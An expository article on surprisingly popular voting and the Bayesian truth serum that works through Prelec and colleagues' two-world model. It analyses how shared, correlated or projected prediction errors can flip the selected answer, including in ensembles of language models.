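# How biased predictions of others' answers change the results of surprisingly popular voting and the Bayesian truth serum

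## The two rules and the predictions they rely on

Surprisingly popular voting and the Bayesian truth serum are methods for gathering information from a group when nobody can check the answers. In both, each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of the other respondents will give each possible answer. Surprisingly popular voting uses these replies to pick one answer for the group, while the Bayesian truth serum uses them to set a payment for each respondent. Both methods favor answers that more people give than the group predicted. Errors in the predictions can therefore change the result even if everyone's answers stay the same.

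Both methods grew out of a weakness in majority voting. The classical case for majority voting is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If every voter independently has a better than even chance of being right, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. Schoenebeck and Tao (2021) point out in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* that the theorem also covers the opposite case. When each voter's chance is below one half, the majority's chance of being right falls towards zero as the group grows.

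In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, for example, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. Most respondents probably knew only that Philadelphia is a large, historic city, while the minority who said no probably also knew that it isn't the capital. A vote counts every answer equally, so the widely known fact outweighed the rarer one. Weighting the votes by confidence would not have changed the result, because both groups were about equally sure of their answers.

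### The rule and the two-coin model

Prelec and colleagues proposed choosing the answer that turns out to be more popular than people predict. An answer's vote share is the fraction of respondents who give it. A respondent's predicted share is their forecast of that fraction, and the mean predicted share is the average over all respondents. The gap is the vote share minus the mean predicted share. On a yes-or-no question, the two answers' gaps are equal in size and opposite in sign, and the surprisingly popular (SP) answer is the one with the positive gap. If 65% of a group votes yes and the mean predicted share for yes is 80%, yes has a gap of −15 percentage points and no has a gap of +15, so the rule selects no.

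Surprisingly popular voting should find the truth because, as Prelec roughly explained it in MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*, "people who expect to be in the minority deserve some extra attention". Someone who knows that Harrisburg is the capital usually knows that other people will say Philadelphia. That person votes no but predicts many yes votes, which lowers the vote share of yes while keeping its predicted share high.

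The formal version is a model with two possible worlds, one in which Philadelphia is the capital and one in which it is not. Each world has its own biased coin, and each respondent privately tosses the coin of the actual world and votes for the side that comes up. In Prelec and colleagues' first illustration, the coin lands on yes 90% of the time in the world where yes is the correct answer and 60% of the time in the world where no is correct. Respondents know both biases but not which coin they have tossed. The majority votes yes in either world, so the majority verdict gives no information about which world is actual.

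Respondents start from a common prior, a probability for each world based on what everybody knows (that Philadelphia is a big city, say). Each then uses Bayes' rule to update on a private signal, here the toss, which makes one world seem more probable than before. To predict the vote, a respondent averages the yes shares in the two worlds, weighting each by how probable that world now seems. The prediction must therefore lie between 60% and 90%. In a large crowd, the actual yes share will be 60% if no is true, which is below nearly every prediction, and 90% if yes is true, which is above nearly every prediction.

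Schoenebeck and Tao prove a slightly stronger result for two worlds and two signals. A yes-voter always predicts more yes votes than a no-voter does, and both predictions fall strictly between the yes-vote shares in the two worlds. Each ideal prediction is therefore on the correct side of the actual vote, even without averaging over respondents.

### The same votes with opposite answers

Prelec and colleagues compare two questions, the one about Philadelphia and another about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). The fractions below are illustrative values from their model, not survey results.

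| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | no | yes |
| Prior probability of yes | 7/12 | 1/3 |
| Yes votes if yes is true | 20/21 | 2/3 |
| Yes votes if no is true | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Actual vote share of yes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Yes-voters' confidence in yes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| No-voters' confidence in no | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Yes share predicted by yes-voters | 6/7 | 1/2 |
| Yes share predicted by no-voters | 5/7 | 1/4 |
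| Mean predicted share of yes | 17/21 | 5/12 |
| Gap for yes | −1/7 | +1/4 |

Before the toss, a voter on the Philadelphia question gives yes a probability of 7/12. The chance of tossing yes is 20/21 if yes is true and 2/3 if it is not, so by Bayes' rule a voter who tosses yes raises the probability of yes to 2/3. This yes-voter then expects a yes share of 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7. A no-voter lowers the probability of yes to 1/6 and expects a yes share of 1/6 × 20/21 + 5/6 × 2/3 = 5/7. Two thirds of the respondents are yes-voters, so the mean predicted yes share is 2/3 × 6/7 + 1/3 × 5/7 = 17/21, about 81%. The actual yes share is 14/21, about 67%. Yes falls short of its predicted share by 3/21, or 1/7, and no exceeds its own by the same amount, so no wins.

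For the Columbia question, the same arithmetic gives predictions of 1/2 and 1/4. The mean prediction is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 5/12, or about 42%. The actual share, 67%, is 25 percentage points higher, so the surprisingly popular answer is also the majority answer.

The two questions have the same vote split and the same confidences, as the middle rows of the table show, but different correct answers. A rule that uses only votes and confidences must therefore give the same answer to both questions and get one wrong. Majority voting gives yes for both and is wrong about Philadelphia, while a rule that follows the more confident camp gives no for both and is wrong about Columbia.

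This result does not depend on the chosen fractions. Prelec and colleagues show in their Theorem 1 that, for any collection of votes and confidences and any answer, there is a prior and a set of coins that would make that answer correct and produce the same votes and confidences. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai, 2021) describes this in econometric terms as an identification problem, because even infinitely many people's reported beliefs about a question generally do not determine its answer. The missing information is how people would have voted if a different answer were correct, which *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) treats as the central point of the whole approach. Knowing that two thirds voted yes is useless without knowing how many would have voted yes in that other case, and only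 respondents' predictions provide any information about that.

### Why the correct answer beats its prediction

In Theorem 2, Prelec and colleagues prove that respondents will on average underestimate the vote for the correct answer unless everyone votes for it. The theorem covers questions with two possible answers and any number of different private signals.

1. Respondents vote for an answer when the probability they give it is above some cutoff, usually one half. Those who vote for the correct answer therefore give it a higher probability than those who vote against it. The prior is a weighted average of the probabilities in these two camps, so it lies between them, and a vote for the correct answer goes together with a probability above the prior.
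2. Bayes' rule turns this around. If a vote for an answer is evidence that the answer is correct, then votes for it must be more common in the world where it is correct than in the world where it is not. The actual vote share of the correct answer is thus the larger of its two possible vote shares.
3. Each respondent predicts a weighted average of those two shares. A weighted average cannot exceed the larger of the numbers that go into it. So no respondent predicts too many votes for the correct answer, and only a respondent who is already certain of the truth predicts exactly enough.
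4. Some respondents are not certain, because some voted for the wrong answer. Their predictions are too low and nobody's are too high, so the mean predicted share is too low.

With only two answers, the wrong one is over-predicted by as much as the correct one is under-predicted, so the rule picks the correct one. The correct answer can win with a third of the votes, as in the Philadelphia example, or with fewer.

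A line of algebra on step 3 also gives the size of the gap. Each respondent's shortfall is the probability that the respondent gives to the wrong world, multiplied by the distance between the two possible vote shares. Averaged over respondents:

gap for the correct answer = (mean probability given to the wrong world) × (difference between the two worlds' vote shares)

In both worked examples, respondents give the wrong world a probability of 1/2 on average. The worlds differ by 2/7 in the vote on Philadelphia and by 1/2 in the vote on Columbia, which gives the gaps of 1/7 and 1/4. A question's margin is the gap that ideal predictions would produce. Margins can be much smaller than in these two examples. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the rule with an option that gets 40% of the vote if it is correct and 30%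 if it is not. Ideal respondents predict 34.1% for it on average, so the rule still gets the answer right, with a margin of about six percentage points.

### What the theorem assumes about the predictions

Ideal respondents are a demanding standard. The theorem requires that:

- every respondent knows how the vote would split in each of the two worlds, including the one that is not actual;
- all of them start from the same prior and differ only in their private signals;
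- each one updates by Bayes' rule and mixes the two vote shares in the right proportion;
- each one reports the resulting number honestly.

It also assumes an infinite crowd whose signals are independent given the state of the world, so sampling error plays no part. Chen and colleagues allow some correlation between signals in their own method, but they warn that even this weaker assumption fits poorly when everyone answering a political question relies on the same few noisy news sources.

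Some of these conditions can fail without changing the result. The rule uses only the sign of the gap, which is right whenever the mean predicted share of the correct answer is below its actual vote share, so individual predictions can be quite poor. Prelec and colleagues consider respondents who find the weighted average too much trouble and instead predict the vote in the world they think more likely. Hosseini and colleagues explain the rule in this simplified form. In the example with the 60% and 90% coins, if the correct answer is no, the 60% who vote yes might predict a 90% yes vote and the 40% who vote no might predict 60%. The mean prediction is then 78%, above the actual 60%, so no still wins. The same shortcut would widen the winning gap on the model's Philadelphia question from 1/7 to 4/21 and narrow it on the Columbia question from 1/4 to 1/6.

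The first condition on the list is much harder to relax. Suppose that the true shares are 60% and 90% as before, that no is correct, and that everyone believes the coin lands on yes 55% of the time in one world and 35% in the other. Even if each respondent reasons flawlessly from those beliefs, every prediction is at most 55%. The actual share of 60% exceeds all of them, so the rule incorrectly selects yes. Flawless reasoning does not prevent this error because the respondents start from wrong beliefs about the group's shares.

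The guarantee also depends on there being only two answers. With three or more, the correct answer still gets more votes than predicted, under a suitable version of the cutoff rule, but a wrong answer may too, so a positive gap no longer identifies the correct answer. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the guarantee as one for two-state questions. For questions with more answers, Prelec and colleagues propose the prediction-normalised vote, which multiplies each answer's vote share by a factor based on what each answer's supporters predict about the other answers. The factor for answer A is a sum of ratios, one for each possible answer. Each ratio is the share that A's supporters predict for that answer, divided by the share that that answer's supporters predict for A. The answer with the highest product wins. This method works if the people who vote for an answer believe in it more strongly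 than anyone else does. With two answers, it always agrees with the simple comparison of actual and predicted votes.

### Payment for honesty

The discussion so far assumes that people report what they think. The Bayesian truth serum (BTS), which Prelec published in 2004, gives them a reason to. Hosseini and colleagues describe it as a precursor of SP with a different objective. BTS scores each respondent instead of choosing an answer for the group. The score depends on whether the respondent's answer proves more common than the group predicted and on how accurate the respondent's own predictions were. Schoenebeck and Tao place BTS at the start of a line of payment schemes under which honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying as long as the others tell the truth. It suits questions without a checkable answer, such as what people think of a new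 product. It can also protect an SP vote from respondents who submit dishonestly low predictions for the option they want to win, because such predictions would reduce their payment. Like SP, BTS compares votes with predictions, so prediction errors also affect its payments, through a logarithmic formula.

### How the rule did with real respondents

Prelec and colleagues also tested SP in seven small studies with a total of 490 yes-or-no items. Three groups, two at MIT and one at Princeton, judged the same 50 statements about state capitals. Thirty-nine workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, answered 80 trivia questions. Twenty-five dermatologists judged whether the skin lesions in 80 photographs were benign or malignant. Art professionals and MIT graduate students with no art training each estimated the prices of 90 twentieth-century artworks, and the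 researchers classed each estimate as above or below $30,000.

Over all 490 items, SP made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. On the state capitals it made 48% fewer. In every study, SP scored highest on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement with the truth that corrects for lucky guesses, although its advantage on the trivia questions was modest. Where respondents also reported their confidence, SP made 24.2% fewer errors than confidence-weighted voting. It made 22.2% fewer than a rule that picks the answer whose supporters are more confident, but this difference was not statistically significant.

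Every statement in the capitals studies named the most populous city of a state as its capital. On questions like these, a familiar name misleads a majority and a few people know better, so SP can be expected to do well. The 48% is weaker evidence of how SP performs when the crowd has no informed minority, or has one that cannot tell what everyone else thinks.

In the art studies, the majority failed for a different reason. Expensive works are rare, so it is reasonable to guess a low price for an unfamiliar picture, but the vote counts this shared background knowledge once for every voter. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, and the majority of the professional panel did so only 10% of the time. Respondents correctly predicted few votes for the expensive category. SP therefore required only about a quarter of the votes, rather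 than half, to call a work expensive, and this removed the bias towards low prices.

None of these respondents could have done the model's calculations, so their predictions must have differed from the ideal ones on many questions. The results suggest that on most questions these differences were too small to reverse the gap, or went in the wrong direction to do so. The crowds were also small, between 20 and 51 people in most of the studies, which adds noise. In simulations with ideal respondents, Prelec and colleagues found that individuals were right 75% of the time, majorities 86%, and SP almost always in large samples. But with 30 respondents and 50 questions, SP's lead over majority vote was statistically significant in only 392 of 1,000 simulated studies, so a single study of ordinary size can easily miss a real advantage.

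Results from later experiments are more mixed than the 2017 figures. Hosseini and colleagues adapted the rule to rankings of four items and tested it on 720 Mechanical Turk participants, with questions on geography, films and artworks. Combining votes with predictions beat a range of conventional voting rules, even where the votes and the predictions taken separately were no better than random guesses. Chen and colleagues asked people to judge the prices of 20 NFTs (tradable digital certificates, usually attached to images). SP classified each price as low or high and was right on 10 of the 20, the score expected from guessing. Their own method, which asks people to report their beliefs more fully, was right on 12, but with so few items the difference was not significant.

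## How large an error changes the answer, and why shared errors do not average out

On the model's Philadelphia question, 33% of the group vote no, and ideal respondents predict on average that 19% will. If errors raised that average to 34%, the rule would select yes, even though no one had changed their vote. The rule's margin for error on this question is therefore 14 percentage points. Whether a crowd's average error exceeds that margin depends partly on how large individual errors are, but in a large crowd it depends mostly on whether those errors are in the same direction.

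### When the answer flips

Take the correct answer to a two-answer question. A respondent's predicted share for it can differ from the ideal prediction for reasons that affect everyone on that question and for reasons peculiar to that respondent:

prediction = ideal prediction + shared error + independent error

The shared error, b, is the same for every respondent on a given question. The independent errors differ from person to person and average zero in a very large crowd. Taking the mean over respondents and subtracting it from the vote share gives:

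gap for the correct answer = margin − b − mean independent error

The rule flips to the wrong answer when the shared error b plus the mean independent error exceeds the margin. An error is positive when respondents predict too many votes for the correct answer. Only positive errors can cause a flip, because negative errors widen the gap between that answer's actual and predicted votes.

The answer to the Columbia question stays the same with an average error of up to 25 points, compared with 14.3 for the Philadelphia question. In Hosseini and colleagues' example with possible vote shares of 40% and 30%, an error of six points is enough to change the answer. The margin for error can never exceed the difference between the vote shares in the two possible worlds, so it is small if people would vote in much the same way whatever the truth was.

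The condition depends only on the average error, so large individual errors are harmless when they cancel out. If half the respondents on the Columbia question predicted 20 points too many yes votes and the other half 20 points too few, the gap would still be 25 points. But a bias that only some respondents share can change the answer. If 40% of respondents on the Philadelphia question predict 40 points too many no votes and the rest predict ideally, the average error is 16 points and the rule selects the wrong answer.

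### Which errors do harm

The effect of an error depends on whether the majority answer is correct and whether respondents overestimate or underestimate its support.

| Majority answer | Predicted share of the majority answer, compared with the ideal | Effect on the correct answer's gap | Selected answer if the error exceeds the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Too low | Widens | Majority answer (correct) |
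| Right | Too high | Narrows | Minority answer (wrong) |
| Wrong | Too low | Narrows | Majority answer (wrong) |
| Wrong | Too high | Widens | Minority answer (correct) |

The comparison in the second column is with the ideal prediction, not the actual vote. On the Philadelphia question, 67% voted yes, but the ideal average prediction is 81%. A forecast of 70% is therefore only 3 points from the vote but counts as 11 points too low under the rule.

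The two harmful cases differ in severity. When respondents predict too little support for a wrong majority, SP selects the majority answer, as a simple vote would have. The group loses the correction that SP was supposed to provide but ends up no worse off than if it had only voted. When respondents predict too much support for a right majority, SP overturns a correct vote. That error makes SP worse than voting, so an organizer choosing between the two methods has more reason to worry about it.

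Prelec and colleagues discuss only the milder case, in which some respondents may find the prediction task too hard and answer 50:50 or guess at random. They think this would move the result closer to majority opinion but not otherwise make it misleading. Even independent random guesses share an error here, because guesses spread evenly between 0 and 100% average 50%, while the ideal average on the Philadelphia question is 81%. Adding more guessers would only bring their average closer to 50%.

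Some papers call SP robust to bias. *Hidden Experts in the Crowd*, for example, uses the phrase for both the original rule and its own confidence-based version. This means bias in the crowd's answers, such as the widespread belief that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. SP can correct that kind of bias by comparing the answers with the predictions, but it has no further information with which to correct a bias in the predictions themselves.

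### What averaging removes

Suppose that each predictor's error has a typical size (standard deviation) of s across many questions, and that the errors of any two predictors on the same question have a correlation of r. The variance of the sum of n errors then consists of n individual variances, each equal to s², and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rs². The mean is the sum divided by n, so its variance is the total divided by n²:

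variance of the mean error = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the same derivation to repeated votes by a language model, replacing s² with the variance of a yes-or-no vote. As the number of predictors grows, the part of the formula containing n shrinks, but the other part, rs², stays the same.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) splits equally correlated model errors into a shared part and an independent part. It writes each error as √r times a factor common to all the models plus √(1 − r) times a noise term of its own, where r is the correlation between any two errors. If each error has variance s², the shared part has variance rs² and the independent part has variance (1 − r)s². Averaging the predictions cancels the independent parts but not the shared part, which is the same in every prediction.

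For the Philadelphia question, let s be 20 percentage points and suppose that the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero. In a crowd of 30, the votes also vary by chance, because the share of people who know about Harrisburg differs from sample to sample. Even with ideal predictions, this gives the gap a standard deviation of 7.4 points. Independent errors of 20 points contribute a standard deviation of 20/√30 = 3.7 points, and the two sources combined give 8.2 points. The margin of 14.3 points is 1.7 times as large, so the wrong answer wins about 4% of the time. More than half of that risk would remain if everybody predicted ideally, because it comes from chance variation in the votes.

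If all 30 respondents make the same error, the mean error still has a standard deviation of 20 points. The margin is now smaller than the typical error, and the wrong answer wins about a quarter of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other crowd sizes and correlations.

| Respondents | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4% | 8% | 19% | 25% |
| 300 | under 0.1% | 2% | 16% | 24% |
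| Unlimited | 0% | 1% | 16% | 24% |

Increasing the number of respondents from 30 to 300 practically removes the risk if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the same increase lowers the risk only from 19% to 16%, and adding more people will not bring it below 16%. A small correlation matters less on this question because the margin is fairly wide, at 14 points. With a correlation of 0.1, the average error in an unlimited crowd has a standard deviation of 6.3 points, which is harmless against that margin but not against the six-point margin in Hosseini and colleagues' example.

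### The effective number of predictors

Another way to express the same limit is to ask how many predictors with independent errors would give an equally precise average. Setting s² divided by that number equal to the variance above gives:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As the number of predictors grows, the effective number of independent predictors approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.1, 30 predictors are equivalent to 7.7 independent ones, and 300 to 9.7. The limit is 10 at that correlation and 2 at a correlation of 0.5. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) proves this limit for panels of language-model judges, assuming every pair of judges has the same correlation.

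*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling, and the related point about forecasts to a 1986 paper by Clemen and Winkler. The 2026 paper also cites a finding that averaging several estimates by one person helps, but less than averaging estimates by different people, presumably because a person's second estimate repeats much of the error in the first. Correlations in practice can be high enough to matter. For example, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts the effective number at about two for nine language models from seven model families.

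Most of these works deal with errors in answers. SP also depends on errors in predictions, which may be more or less correlated than the same crowd's answers. People may disagree about a political question but all share a mistaken idea of what the public thinks, for example because they follow the same news.

Predictors can share a large error even when the measured correlation between their errors is low. The usual correlation coefficient is calculated after subtracting each predictor's average error, which removes any error that is the same on every question. Suppose that all respondents overestimate the correct answer's vote share by exactly 15 percentage points on every question. Their errors do not vary, so there is no correlation to measure, yet the answer to the Philadelphia question flips every time. The variance formula covers only the part of the error that changes from one question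 to the next, so a constant bias has to be subtracted from the margin separately.

### Independent errors that do not cancel

The 4% figure also depends on an assumption that real predictions cannot quite satisfy, because no one can predict a yes vote above 100%. In the Philadelphia example, a yes-voter's ideal prediction is 86%, so a real prediction can be at most 14 points too high but as much as 86 points too low.

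The model in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* has no term for an error that respondents share. It treats each prediction as a random draw from a normal curve around the ideal value, cut off at 0 and 100%, with independent errors and the same noise level for all respondents. If everyone's predictions are off in the same direction, the error distorts the model's other estimates, for instance those of the votes in the two worlds.

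Cutting off the curve produces a shared error even though the draws are independent. If the curve has a standard deviation of 20 points before the cut, the average prediction falls from 86% to 78% for yes-voters and from 71% to 68% for no-voters. The mean predicted share of yes drops by 6.4 points, which reduces the margin by nearly half, to 7.9 points. With 30 respondents, the wrong answer then wins about 17% of the time instead of 4%. Because the margin is still positive, this risk approaches zero as the crowd grows.

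With enough noise, even an unlimited crowd would wrongly select yes every time. The model allows a variance of up to 0.5, or a standard deviation of about 71 points. At that level, the cut-off curve is almost flat, and the mean predicted yes share falls to about 55%, well below the actual 67%. Independent errors are therefore safe only if they also average zero, which is least likely when the ideal prediction is close to 0 or 100%.

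### A condition for beliefs that are wrong on average

The closest published counterpart of the flip condition is a result that Chen and colleagues prove for their own method. Respondents state how probable they consider each answer and what they expect the group's average probability to be. The method uses these replies to calculate the average that respondents would expect in each world, then selects the world whose expected average is closest to the actual one.

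In one version of their model, respondents interpret their own evidence correctly but have wrong beliefs about these averages. The errors are independent across respondents, but their mean need not be zero, because Chen and colleagues want to allow for the systematic biases they note have been observed in practice. In a very large group, the individual parts of the errors cancel and the mean error remains. On any single question, a shared error has the same effect as this mean error. The method still finds the truth if, for every pair of worlds, the sizes of the two mean errors add up to less than the distance between the worlds' average beliefs.

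A similar condition for SP follows from the flip condition. Suppose that respondents overestimate the correct answer's vote share by x in the actual world and by y in the other world. A respondent who gives the wrong world probability q mixes the two and so predicts (1 − q)x + qy too many votes. The margin, as before, is the mean of q times the difference between the worlds' vote shares. With a mean q of one half, as in the Philadelphia and Columbia examples, the rule fails when:

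x + y > difference between the two worlds' vote shares

For Philadelphia, the difference is 29 points, so the rule would still work if respondents overestimated the no vote by 10 points in one world and 15 in the other. When both errors are positive, this limit is the same as the one in Chen and colleagues' theorem, except that it uses vote shares instead of average beliefs.

The two conditions diverge when respondents are surer of the truth. If they give the wrong world a probability of only 0.2 on average, equal errors in both worlds change SP's answer once they exceed a fifth of the difference between the vote shares. Chen and colleagues' condition allows equal errors of up to half the difference between the average beliefs. Their method tolerates proportionally larger errors because it first reconstructs what respondents expect in each world, whereas SP uses a prediction that mixes the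 two expectations. But it requires more of respondents, who have to report probabilities and predict the average probability instead of the vote shares.

### When respondents already know how the group votes

Helping respondents learn more about the crowd can remedy bad predictions, but some kinds of knowledge shrink the margin.

Suppose that respondents know roughly how the vote has split, perhaps because they have seen a poll on the same question, but do not know which answer is correct. Each of them gives this knowledge a weight of k and the ideal prediction a weight of 1 − k:

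prediction = k × actual vote share + (1 − k) × ideal prediction

Subtracting the average of these predictions from the vote share leaves:

gap for the correct answer = (1 − k) × margin

At k = 0.8, the mean predicted yes share on the Philadelphia question falls from 81% to 69.5%, close to the actual 67%. The predictions are much more accurate, but Philadelphia's margin falls from 14.3 points to 2.9, and Columbia's from 25 to 5. At k = 1, everyone predicts the vote perfectly, so both answers have a gap of zero and the rule cannot choose between them.

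An ideal respondent in the model who learned the actual split would also learn the right answer. Someone who knows that yes gets 95% of the vote if Philadelphia is the capital and 67% if it isn't will conclude that it isn't once they hear that 67% voted yes. The formula instead describes people who know the split but not what it would have been if the other answer were true. That situation is probably more common outside the model, because people who have read a poll hardly ever know what its result would have been otherwise.

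A smaller margin makes the rule less reliable only if the errors do not shrink in proportion. If knowledge of the vote replaces 80% of a flawed prediction, the margin and the error both shrink by 80%, and the rule selects the same answer as before. Errors that do not shrink this way include rounding, a habit of shifting every forecast in one direction, and chance variation in a small sample of voters.

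If shared errors of 20 points remained on the Philadelphia question, the wrong answer would win 44% of the time at k = 0.8, compared with 24% at k = 0. To keep the risk at 24%, the typical error would have to fall to four points. With independent errors of 20 points and 30 respondents who know the split from a much larger earlier poll, the risk rises from 4% to about 38%. Most of this comes from the 30 respondents' own votes, whose split can easily differ from the poll's by more than 2.9 points. Bringing the risk back to 4% would take about 900 respondents.

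The margin also depends on which voters know the actual split. On the Philadelphia question, yes-voters predict 19 points too many yes votes and no-voters predict only 5 points too many. Since yes-voters are also two thirds of the crowd, their error accounts for 12.7 of the margin's 14.3 points. The rule works on this question mainly because the people who are wrong about the capital also overestimate how many others agree with them. The margin would shrink to 1.6 points if only the yes-voters learned the actual split, but to 12.7 points if only the no-voters did.

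This complicates some of the practical advice in Prelec and colleagues' supplement. They suggest, as speculations for future testing, paying respondents for accurate predictions and telling them about the composition of the sample. In their Princeton study of state capitals, the two respondents with the most accurate predictions each received a $15 bonus. Such payments are reasonable when respondents can rely only on their own reasoning, because they reward careful thought. But a respondent who could look up the vote would earn more than an ideal respondent, with a prediction that added nothing to the margin.

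Information about the sample's composition is less of a problem. Knowing that the other respondents are business students, for example, helps a person judge how such a group would vote if Philadelphia were the capital and if it were not. This reduces the errors x and y in the previous section without removing the difference between the two worlds. An organizer who wants better predictions should therefore describe the group to respondents but not show them its votes, including votes from earlier rounds of the same question.

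### Accurate predictions in small groups

The theorem guarantees a positive margin only for an unlimited crowd whose members differ only in their private signals. Two published analyses drop these assumptions but still assume accurate predictions.

In *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information*, Pan, Chen and Kong (2023) study two experts who each recommend either launching a product now or waiting, and who each state the probability that the other will recommend a launch. A decision rule's regret is its worst-case shortfall in the chance of being right, compared with someone who knows how the experts' evidence relates to the truth. If the two experts' evidence can be correlated in any way, predictions do not lower the regret that a rule can guarantee. No rule can guarantee a regret below 0.5, and always following the first expert already guarantees 0.5.

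Predictions can help when the experts' evidence is independent given the truth. The lowest regret that a deterministic rule can guarantee then falls from 0.5 to 1/3. When the two experts disagree, the rule that achieves this follows the one who better predicted the other's recommendation.

For a crowd of two, following the expert who better predicts the other's recommendation gives the same answer as the SP rule. In the paper's example, one expert recommends a launch and gives a 40% chance that the other will too, while the second recommends waiting and gives a 20% chance that the first will recommend a launch. The first expert's prediction is off by 40 points and the second's by 80, so the rule follows the first. SP also selects the launch, because 50% recommended it and the mean prediction was lower, at 30%.

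With only two experts, predictions are of little use even when the experts' evidence is independent and nobody makes an error in predicting. A rule that tosses a coin whenever the experts disagree has a regret of 0.25, and no rule that uses predictions does better if the experts may differ in ability. If they have equal ability and always make different recommendations when their evidence differs, predictions reduce the lowest achievable regret only from 0.1716 to 0.1673.

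The second analysis, *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025), considers small groups of language models with unequal accuracy. The researchers calculate the predictions from how often the models' answers have matched on many other questions, rather than asking the models to predict one another's answers. These predictions are accurate apart from sampling error, but SP can still select the wrong answer.

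In one of their examples, two of four models are always right and the other two guess between two options. When both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied. The two reliable models always agree, so each one's answer fully predicts the other's. As a result, the correct answer is expected to get 2.33 of the four votes but gets only two, so surprisingly popular (SP) voting selects the wrong answer. Across all outcomes, SP is right 75% of the time, while majority voting with random tie-breaking is right 87.5% of the time.

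Ai and colleagues prove a general version of this result for models that do at least as well as guessing and whose answers are independent given the truth. They compare how far the correct answer's votes exceed each method's threshold, which is an equal share of the votes for majority voting and the predicted number of votes for SP. On average, this margin is never larger under SP than under majority voting. For example, in an infinitely large crowd of models that are each right 75% of the time on a two-option question, the correct answer's vote share is 25 percentage points above an equal share but only about 19 points above the mean prediction.

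A larger average lead does not always mean more correct decisions, but in their simulation, majority voting was also more accurate than SP. With four models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, majority voting selected the correct answer on 85.1% of 10,000 two-option questions and SP on 79.9%. The best single model was correct on 90.3%. SP also trailed majority voting with four, six, eight or ten options.

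Ai and colleagues attribute the result to the ability of language models, which they think have fewer of the systematic biases that SP corrects in human crowds. Their setup may be just as important. They shuffle the option labels on every question and pool the questions before calculating the predictions, so the predictions reflect how often two models agree in general, but not whether a particular wrong answer, like Philadelphia, is especially tempting. SP needs this information about each question to discount a popular mistake, and pooled predictions cannot provide it, however accurate they are.

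## When projecting one's own answer onto others helps

The errors in the previous section were mostly unrelated to the respondent's own answer. But people who give an answer tend to predict more votes for it than people who don't, which psychologists call egocentric projection. Projection pushes the two groups' predictions in opposite directions, so its effects partly cancel out in the mean predicted share. The remaining effect can make the correct answer win or lose, depending on how much each group projects and how large it is.

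### A bias that is partly rational

In the best-known demonstration of projection, Ross, Greene and House (*The “False Consensus Effect”*, 1977) asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Sixty percent agreed. On average, those who agreed estimated that 62% of their peers would also agree, while those who refused estimated 33%, so each group thought it was in the majority. In a separate questionnaire, students read about choices such as whether to let a supermarket use their remarks in a commercial. Across four such stories, students who chose an option estimated its popularity to be 17 percentage points higher than students who rejected it did.

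Ross and colleagues define the false consensus effect as people thinking their own choice is more common than people who chose differently think it is. Someone can therefore show the effect and still expect to be outnumbered. A tightrope walker, for example, knows that few people walk tightropes but thinks it less unusual than other people do. In the Philadelphia model, no-voters predict that 71% of the group will vote yes, so they expect to be in the minority. They still show the effect, because yes-voters predict that 86% will vote yes.

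Those predictions are ideal, so the effect can't be a mistake in itself. The psychologist Robyn Dawes first made this argument in 1989. In *A message from psychologists to economists* (1999), he explains it with a bag of red and blue chips in unknown proportions. If one person draws a blue chip and another draws a red one, they should give different estimates of the share of blue chips. If a single draw shouldn't change an estimate, then neither should the next draw, nor eventually a sample of 100,000. A person's own answer is also a sample of one. A Stanford student can learn as much about Stanford students from their own answer as from any other student's.

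If every percentage of blue chips is equally likely before any draws, the best estimate after drawing k blue chips in n draws is (k + 1)/(n + 2). After one draw, the estimate is 2/3 if the chip is blue and 1/3 if it is red. The estimates of people who gave opposite answers, and who knew nothing else about the group, should therefore differ by 33 percentage points, slightly more than the 29 points in the sandwich-board study.

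Projection moves estimates in the right direction on average because more people are in majorities than in minorities, though it makes some individual estimates worse. Dawes gives an example with three people and two yes-or-no items, in which two people give the same pair of answers and the third gives the opposite pair. If everyone predicts 56% agreement with their own answers instead of 50%, the third person's estimates get worse, but the other two people's improve, and the group's mean squared error falls by 11%. The Bayesian truth serum's incentive for honesty also relies on people treating their own answers as evidence about others.

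People who already know a lot about a group have less to learn from their own answer. For the two-coin model, a short calculation gives the right amount of projection:

difference between the two camps' ideal predictions = variance of the possible vote shares / [m(1 − m)]

Here m is the vote share that a respondent expects before considering their own answer. On the Philadelphia question, the possible yes shares are 95% and 67%, and the predictions of yes and no voters should differ by 14 points. On the Columbia question, the possible shares are further apart, and the predictions should differ by 25 points.

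Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, accept that some projection is rational but find that people project too much. In one experiment, 222 students read about the sandwich-board study and estimated how many people had agreed to wear the sign. They then imagined meeting one randomly chosen participant, then three, then twenty, all of whom had agreed. Krueger and Clement calculated that after twenty, a student's own choice should change the estimate by only 4.55 points. The estimates of students who would have agreed and those who would have refused still differed by 14.89 points, not much less than the 19.76 points before they imagined meeting anyone.

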